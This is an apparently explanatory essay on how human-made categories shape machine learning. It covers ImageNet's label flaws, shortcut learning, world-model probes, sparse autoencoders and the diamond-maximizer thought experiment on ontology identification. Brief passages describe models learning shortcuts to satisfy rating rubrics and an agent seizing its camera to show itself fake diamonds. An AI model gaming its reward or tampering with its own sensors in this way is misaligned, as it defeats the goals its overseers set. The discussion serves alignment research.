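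| Institutions | Overselling will cost learned systems their customers' trust, and secrecy will hide their faults | Doesn't bear on what categories they learn |

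## ImageNet: a hand-made taxonomy used to grade learned models

Computer vision is one of Sutton's examples of learning overtaking hand-written knowledge. Its best-known success came in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. The network learned its own features from the pictures, without being told what a wheel or an ear looks like. But it had to sort the pictures into 1,000 categories taken from WordNet, a database in which linguists and their assistants had arranged English nouns into a hierarchy by hand.

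### From nouns to labelled pictures

WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a synset, such as "laptop, laptop computer". It gives each synset a short definition and places it under a more general synset, as with coffee table under table. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find hundreds of pictures for most of WordNet's 80,000 synsets, and called the result an "ontology of images". By 2014, ImageNet had about 14 million pictures for nearly 22,000 synsets.

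Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organizers chose 1,000 of these for the contest. To prevent overlap, they required that no class be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, which rules out having both "dog" and "whippet". (From 2012, 120 of the classes were breeds of dog.)

Software then searched the web for each synset's words in several languages, sometimes adding the parent's name, as in "whippet dog". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw the synset's definition and a set of candidate pictures, and selected those that contained the object. A picture entered the dataset if enough workers agreed. Each picture's label came from the search query, and workers only confirmed or rejected it, without seeing the other 999 classes.

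Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand and found five errors, so they put the labels' precision at 99.7%.

### One right answer per picture

A network built for this task ends with 1,000 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, one for each class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, −ln(p) for the labelled class. Suppose a photograph of a computer and a monitor on a desk is labelled "desktop computer". If the network gives "monitor" a probability of 0.6 and "desktop computer" 0.3, the loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. Raising "desktop computer" to 0.6 cuts the loss to about 0.5, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so "monitor" must fall to 0.4 or less. Training therefore treats "monitor" as a wrong answer even though there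 is one in the photograph.

A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to determine which one the label names. The organizers knew this, so they let each program give five answers and counted it correct if one matched the label. By this top-5 measure, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, when the contest ended. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. Researchers still use the contest's 50,000 validation pictures, mostly with the top-1 measure, which counts only a program's first answer.

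### Sunglass and sunglasses

The 1,000 classes include both "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades" and "sunglass". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. The two synsets are clearly different, and neither is an ancestor of the other, so they pass the organizers' test for overlap.

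The distinction between "sunglass" and "sunglasses" disappeared when people collected the pictures, and both classes ended up with pictures of sunglasses. A search for "sunglass" presumably returned mostly sunglasses. The workers saw the definition, but many probably looked at a pair of sunglasses, read the word "sunglass" and clicked yes.

Each class has 50 validation pictures. A model that recognizes sunglasses perfectly has no proper way to tell the two classes apart, so it should get about 50 of the 100 right by guessing. If it does much better, it must have learned some difference between the two sets of search results that is unrelated to what the objects are.

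WordNet's classification of burning lenses is fine. The mistake was in connecting the words to things, the step that Brooks and Harnad thought symbolic AI had neglected. In the earlier example of gravity drowning, by contrast, the classification itself was bad and led to false conclusions.

### Asking people again

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had workers re-examine 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. They took possible labels from the original dataset and from the top five predictions of ten models, then asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's creators had. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one.

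New workers then saw the most plausible labels side by side, picked one for each distinct object, and named the main object. More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most workers named a main object different from the official label.

Tsipras and colleagues found that models' top-1 accuracy was more than ten points lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when they counted the name of any object in the picture as correct. Many of the apparent errors were therefore correct descriptions. But for some pairs of overlapping classes, even the best models scored below 40%, and none did much better than chance at telling the two apart.

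In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set to find out how much of the measured progress was real. They kept the original label wherever six varied models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. Five workers judged each proposed label, and a picture could end up with several labels or none.

They then compared models' scores on the old and new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the old labels came with about 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, it came with only 0.51. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, since the models already scored higher on the new labels and had less room to improve. But the original labels scored only 90.0% against the new ones, while two models scored about 90.5%. When a model that accurate improves its official score, it might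 only be getting better at reproducing the old labels' mistakes.

The new labels have a weakness too. Every candidate except the original labels came from a model, so the workers couldn't add an object that all the models had missed.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning probably explains how a model can predict a label that doesn't describe the picture's main object. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A model learns a shortcut when it fits the labels by using cues that people did not intend, such as the background. The cue works on ordinary test pictures because they come from the same source as the training pictures, but the model may fail when the same object appears in different surroundings.

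Beyer and colleagues found that 87% of the pictures in ImageNet's "desktop computer" class also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, both of which have their own classes. A program that identified every object correctly and named one at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time.

The models may partly be naming whatever is most prominent, which is usually the computer. But Tsipras and colleagues found that models also beat random choice by a wide margin at predicting the ImageNet label on the 650 pictures in which people chose a different main object. One example is the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German military helmet, which usually appears in pictures with a more prominent military uniform. A model can learn that uniforms often appear in pictures from the helmet class, while helmets rarely appear in pictures from the uniform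 class. This raises its score on ImageNet but would be a poor guide to what an ordinary photograph shows.

This is the kind of result that Dreyfus's view predicts. The official score can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut produces the official answer.

### Categories for people

The ImageNet contest has only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reviewed them all. In that review, twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Some were slurs, and others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", are ordinary words that could cause offense if a program applied them to a stranger's photograph.

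Online workers rated the remaining 1,239 categories from 1 to 5 by how easily they could form a mental image of each. Only 158 averaged 4 or more. The rest included "policyholder", "epidemiologist" and "vegetarian". An insurance company's database needs the category of policyholders, but a photograph doesn't show who has a policy. WordNet covers so much because its makers didn't design it for any one task, so it includes many categories that don't suit labeling photographs. The HPKB engineers faced the same trade-off between reusability and usability.

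These categories still had pictures, because a search engine always returns something and people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture matches a word. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the categories that the students had considered safe. It was right 63.8% of the time on the categories that people could easily picture and 53.0% on the others. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, even though people gave that category only 2.5 for how easy it was to picture. The pictures were full of ancient artifacts, and some had no people in them. The high score shows that the pictures have something in common, but not that the network can recognize an ancient person.

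The network scored only 40% on "bridegroom", which had a perfect rating of 5. It often confused WordNet's two synsets for the word, one for a man who has recently married and the other for a man taking part in his own wedding.

The team had suspended downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, and ImageNet's website later announced the removal of 2,702 categories for people.

### Learning from free text

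In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, with no fixed list of classes. One part of CLIP turns pictures into vectors, and another does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a researcher enters the possible class names as text, and CLIP picks the name whose vector is nearest to the picture's.

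The researcher can now change the categories without retraining the model, but the exact wording strongly affects accuracy. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on ImageNet's class for reddish-brown horses. It scored 0% with WordNet's name, "sorrel", which more often refers to a plant, and 98% with "common sorrel horse". It scored only 48% on the class "canoe" because the label was wrong. Every validation picture in that class shows a kayak, and the score rose to 100% when they renamed the class "kayak".

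Newer models answer in ordinary sentences, so someone has to decide whether "steel arch bridge" counts as one of the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tried several ways of doing this on 31,250 validation pictures. In the strictest, the model sees the full list of classes, and any answer that isn't on it is wrong. A more lenient method converts such answers to the class with the most similar name. In the third, the model sees no list, and the researchers match whatever it writes to the nearest class. The percentages below use the original labels:

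| Model | Must name a class on the list | Other answers converted to the nearest class | No list, free answer matched afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision is about 21 points behind InternVL3.5 under the strictest method and almost 3 points ahead when both answer freely. These models are no longer current, but rankings of other models can also depend on how people translate free answers into human-made categories, much as the Halo programs depended on engineers to translate the exam.

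### Rewriting the categories while using them

In the most recent and most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 validation pictures and draw a box around each object. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

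That is far from the 0.3% error rate that Russakovsky and colleagues reported. One reason is that anyone who checks a single label without knowing the alternatives will miss many mistakes. When Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the class "black-footed ferret" in 2024, only one of its 50 validation pictures showed that species. Most showed domestic ferrets, which a non-expert would easily accept. Volkov and colleagues also revised the definitions of some classes, so part of the 12% comes from those changes.

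They had expected to write the guidelines first and then apply them, but new cases kept forcing them to change the rules, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face. They added markers for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text. At first they asked for every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they settled for objects that stand out at first sight. Digital's engineers had revised XCON's rules in much the same way, but their catalog changed because the company made new computers, while ImageNet's pictures have stayed the same since 2012.

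The corrections helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.4, a general model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91.4%. EVA-02 is still better at this task, but it had probably learned some of the labels' errors along with the categories, so it lost about as many points from the corrections as it gained.

Human categories also affect models that are never tested on images. A rating rubric, a list of criteria for scoring open-ended answers, is a small ontology of what makes an answer good. Oka's 2025 test of relevance used one. A language model can apply a rubric to answers nobody foresaw, but a quality missing from the criteria has no direct effect on the score. When developers use such scores in training, the model learns to satisfy the rubric, and it can learn shortcuts for doing that too.

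Safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, also need categories. Someone has to decide whether a poisoning in a detective story counts as instructions for poisoning, a question much like whether a toy gun is a gun. Yang and colleagues warned that what people find offensive is subjective and keeps changing. A classifier trained on one group's judgments keeps applying them until someone labels new examples or rewrites the policy.

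## Looking for human categories inside trained models

A model's ImageNet score measures how often it gives the answers people wanted, but a model can give those answers without sorting the world the way people do. For example, it can name a helmet correctly because it recognized the uniform. To find out whether trained networks use human categories, researchers have tested how the networks adapt to new tasks, decomposed their internal vectors, and compared one network's vectors with another's.

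### From orbits to forces

Physics is a convenient place to look because nobody disputes which categories are right. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with masses and forces, concepts that also apply to cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that matches Kepler's predictions also learns Newton's concepts.

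They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r:

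F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on the new task of predicting this force. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that already had Newton's concepts should have needed little more than this.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they gave a simple algorithm the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

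A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the force on the planet is hard to infer from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the true force at two moments in each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly error. The five formulas show that the network doesn't apply Newton's law, but not that it applies five odd laws instead.

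### The inductive bias probe

A network might do badly on force for some reason peculiar to force. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The network sees only the moves (left, right or stay), and the walker always starts at position 1, so "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

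1. The researchers specify the true states, here the five positions.
2. They randomly assign each position a 0 or a 1, and label 100 sequences of moves accordingly.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples and record its answers for new sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. They check whether each copy gives the same answer for sequences that end in the same position, and whether the copies often give different answers for sequences that end in different positions.

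Let m(x) be a copy's answer for sequence x, and φ(x) the position where x ends. The two scores are:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, even though every move it had predicted in ordinary use was legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

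For the planets, the labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and their outputs often differed even when the states were similar.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to write out the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same moves. So a network's category may be closer to "positions that allow these moves", which is all that the training task requires.

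This is hard to reconcile with earlier work in which Nanda and colleagues could read the state of nearly every square from an Othello network and change its moves by editing a square. The conflict may arise partly because the probe labels whole boards at random. A network that stores 64 separate squares would tend to produce similar outputs for similar boards, which lowers its D-IB. That doesn't explain why the network sometimes produces different outputs for the same board.

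The probe also seems to miss useful information that a model learns in training. On Othello, the trained transformer did no better than an untrained one on R-IB (0.70 against 0.71) and worse on D-IB (0.62 against 0.84). But when the task was to identify which color had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Training had therefore given it some information about the board that carried over to a new task.

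### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Before training, the network therefore had no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 were next to each other in space. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the bins' vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network that represents position this poorly can't compute distances well, let alone 1/r².

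Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. These networks predicted orbits well. What they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
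| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's laws explain why two positions make such a difference. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last contains the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has very little data for fitting an ellipse, so computing the acceleration is probably easier. A network that sees 100 positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse, and this gave more accurate predictions. A network can therefore fail a test for Newtonian force even though it has learned another human category, the ellipse.

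The task was easier than the original because the sun always had the same mass and the force depended only on position. The evidence also comes from linear probes, not from adapting the networks to new tasks as Vafa and colleagues did. The researchers knew to show the network two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that advantage, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for.

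*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins but changed other parts of the training. The network that learned forces best used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own internal vector for a planet would change from one moment to the next. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 when the two agree, averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, so even the better network is far from Newton's law, in which the force always points toward the star. The improvement also rests on a single training run.

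In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) likewise trained transformers to predict their own next internal state and reported gains in reasoning and planning.

### What a probe can establish

A planet's coordinates determine the direction of the force on it, and any network that predicts orbits has to take in the coordinates. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the direction from the coordinates, and its success wouldn't be evidence that the network does. Linear probes reduce this risk because they are simple, but they can miss a category, as they did at first with Othello. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may be able to read several sets of categories from the same vectors, and it can't determine which the network uses. Truth probes, which are meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, have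 the same problem.

| Test | What a success supports | What a failure may mean instead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The vectors contain the information in a simple form | The researcher chose the wrong category, or the network stores it in a more complicated way |
| Editing the vectors | The network uses the information for this output | The edit was too crude, or other parts of the network made up for it |
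| Inductive bias probe | The network relies on the category when it learns something new | The network has the category, but fine-tuning didn't bring it into use |

Comparisons between types of network suggest that a category can be easy to read in a trained model without having much influence on new learning. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers trained on the paths of walkers heading for a target on a grid. Their early processing turned the path into a readable map of the walker's situation, which later stages used to predict the next step. Recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, predicted equally well but didn't keep the map as a separate stage. In the five-position test of Vafa and colleagues, however, the LSTM did much better than the transformer. These results don't conflict, because the tasks differ.

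Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Models of this kind can state Newton's law when asked, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models had the concept and didn't recognize that it applied. (They are now old, and newer ones may do better.)

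### How a sparse autoencoder works

All these tests require a researcher to name the category in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for categories without naming them first.

Researchers first hoped that each neuron in a network would stand for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

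The autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these directions. It takes a vector x from a language model, perhaps 768 numbers long, and re-expresses it as a much longer list f, nearly all zeros:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

In the basic version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W₂. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, and then the constant b₂ gives x̂, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimizes this loss:

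L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes lost information and the second penalizes latent activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with a few latents, and a larger λ makes it use fewer. Nobody specifies what a latent should stand for. After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it and suggests a label, such as "legal terms".

### Blue squares and missing metal

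The penalty on activity also affects which categories the autoencoder finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with colored shapes. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the input is a blue square. Two latents, one for each property, can each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.4. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the single latent gives a lower loss. With three colors and three shapes, a large dictionary may end up with latents for the nine combinations instead of the six simple properties.

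In a related effect called feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Feature absorption is more troublesome for anyone who relies on a latent's label. A general latent stays inactive in some cases it should cover, because a more specific latent is active instead. For example, a "metal" latent might be active for pans and forks but not for gold-rimmed mugs, because a "gold" latent already includes the direction for metal. Someone who used the "metal" latent to screen dishes for the microwave would miss the mugs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the effect with latents for the first letters of words and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

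### Is there a right dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness was to move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check whether the smaller one then reconstructed vectors more accurately. If it did, the latents had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The test used dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on the language model GPT-2. The larger dictionary had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

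Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder described the first one's 49,152 latents as combinations of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

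So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete and the larger ones are not atomic, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose whatever size suits their task. The evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the larger ones are not atomic, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the description "famous German-speaking scientist" fits people other than Einstein. The network may well represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those of his traits.

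A more basic doubt is whether autoencoders find real features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variance, usually considered a good result. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the same number of latents active for every vector, recovered 43%.

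They then trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a language model could explain their latents, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making precise edits to the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In one version, each direction could still move up to 37 degrees from its random start, so some learning was possible. Even so, a latent with a convincing label isn't good evidence that the network uses that category, because partly random autoencoders produce such latents too. A missing latent is also weak evidence that the network lacks a category, since the category may be rare, absorbed by another latent, or lost in the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

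### Concepts that contradict each other

The knowledge base in the microwave example had no term for metal trim, and nothing in the program indicated the gap. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such gaps by comparing people's concepts with those inside a trained network. It defines concept frustration as a contradiction that arises when a concept missing from an ontology relates the known concepts in a way the ontology can't accommodate.

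In one example, a person who believes the Earth is flat describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. These observations make no sense without the concept of depth, which the person lacks.

The formal test uses three similarities, each between −1 and 1. Z is the similarity between two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to some direction that an autoencoder has found in the network. The three are frustrated if:

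sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Here the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The negative Z is surprising because you would expect two things that both oppose a third to go together.

Parisini and colleagues measure similarity by weighting each direction by how strongly it affects the answer of another network trained on the same task, with the most weight on borderline cases. In 50 simulations of each kind, their measure of frustration was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while the version based on ordinary, unweighted geometric similarity did not distinguish the two. They also report that in real language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept changed how the known concepts related to each other and brought them closer to the network's own representation.

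A high score suggests that the human list lacks something relevant to the task, but a person still has to work out what. A low score is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the method takes its candidates for the missing concept from a sparse autoencoder and can overlook any concept the autoencoder has missed. Mismatched signs are also common among things that are only weakly related. The overall score multiplies S₁ by S₂, so weak relationships contribute little, but interpreting it still requires a baseline, such as the flat Earth, for a normal amount of frustration.

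### Do different networks converge?

If networks with different designs and data kept finding the same categories, those categories would probably reflect the world rather than accidents of training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening. It argues that few representations can support a very wide range of tasks, so networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn to do more. It also argues that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text approach the same statistical model of the events behind both. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. The theory of natural latents also predicts that different learners will find some of the same categories.

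Two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number, because one network might arrange the items the same way as the other but rotated. Most methods compare relationships between items instead. Representational similarity analysis lists how similar each pair of items is in each network, then correlates the two lists. Procrustes analysis rotates, shifts and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining error.

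Huh and colleagues mainly used nearest neighbors. For an item x, take the k most similar items according to network A, and the k most similar according to network B. The score is the share they have in common, averaged over all items:

score = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

Huh and colleagues gave about 1,000 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two kinds of model shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors out of ten. That is still well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

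The best later evidence in favor comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), in which Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate vectors from one text model into those of another without any matched examples. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true vectors, which would be very unlikely unless the two models' vectors were arranged in similar shapes. But these models all learned from text, probably much of it the same, so this is weaker evidence about networks trained on different kinds of data.

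Two papers from 2026 are more skeptical. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so even unrelated networks can look alike on some measures. Once they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are neighbors.

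In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement falls substantially when the comparison includes millions of items instead of about a thousand. This makes sense if the networks share only coarse categories. In a small collection, a whippet's nearest neighbor may be any other dog, but a very large collection contains many whippets, and the networks have to pick the same one.

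Two networks can match perfectly on which items are neighbors and still draw different boundaries. Both could place the gold-rimmed mug among other mugs while only one separates dishes with metal from dishes without. A low score can also mislead, because two networks may contain the same information but weight it differently. If much of one network's vector encodes color and much of the other's encodes shape, different items will be close together in each, even though a probe could recover both properties from either network.

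Agreement between networks also doesn't show that they agree with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 language models' judgments of 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, with people's. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects and used Procrustes analysis to compare it with a map based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

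Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training on following requests, matched people significantly better than models without it. The number of parameters had little influence, though one would expect it to matter more if scale alone made models' categories more human. Instruction tuning may have helped partly because of the test's format, since a model without it is more likely to misunderstand a direct question. Because the study measured answers and not internal vectors, it can't distinguish a model that has human-like categories from one that has learned which answers people give.

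## The diamond maximizer: tying a goal to a changing world model

If a researcher misreads a category inside a trained network, the immediate result is a wrong description. The stakes are higher when an agent's goal depends on the category, because an agent that keeps learning will revise its model of the world, and a goal stated in the old model's terms may then refer to nothing in the new one.

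In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) turned this difficulty into a thought experiment. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given a computer of practically unlimited power. Diamond serves as the goal because it has a short, exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. Fairness has no such definition, and the complexity of human values may be the only reason researchers can't specify an agent that pursues it. That explanation doesn't apply to diamond, so if they can't specify a diamond maximizer either, something else must be hard.

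Even this definition needed a correction. The text originally required bonds to three other carbon atoms, so an agent built to that version would have made graphite. The number was changed after a reader asked whether it should be four.

A companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, describes two obstacles that remain. The first, the unknown substrate, is that the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons turned out to contain quarks and quarks may contain something else. The second, unknown representation, is that even programmers who know exactly what a diamond is may be unable to find one in the agent's model of the world. Ontology identification is the task of overcoming both.

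### Programs that only predict a webcam

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It predicts the observations and rewards it will receive by considering every program that could generate them from its actions. Among programs that fit the data so far, it gives shorter ones more weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

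To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, you would replace its reward with a count of diamonds. But AIXI only requires the programs it uses as world models to take its actions as input and output its observations. They can do anything in between. If a program predicts the next webcam image, people can interpret that output because they know the webcam's format, but no general rule converts the program's internal workings into a number of diamonds.

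One successful program might track every atom in a format nobody recognizes. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program simulates a universe containing a superintelligent civilization that works out what AIXI will observe next. A rule for counting diamonds would then have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts and look for a concept that resembles diamond. Probes and sparse autoencoders can sometimes find a category in a particular network, but they are far from providing a rule that works on any program.

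Defining the goal in terms of webcam images doesn't help, because an agent whose goal is to see diamonds can take control of its camera and show itself pictures of them.

### A goal written in atoms

The second version of the thought experiment fixes the representation in advance. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each hypothesis lists the atoms, with a number for each atom's type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the goal is to maximize:

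U = the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects

The programmers can run this count on any future the agent considers, so they have solved the problem of unknown representation. Like knowledge engineers, they did it by choosing the categories themselves.

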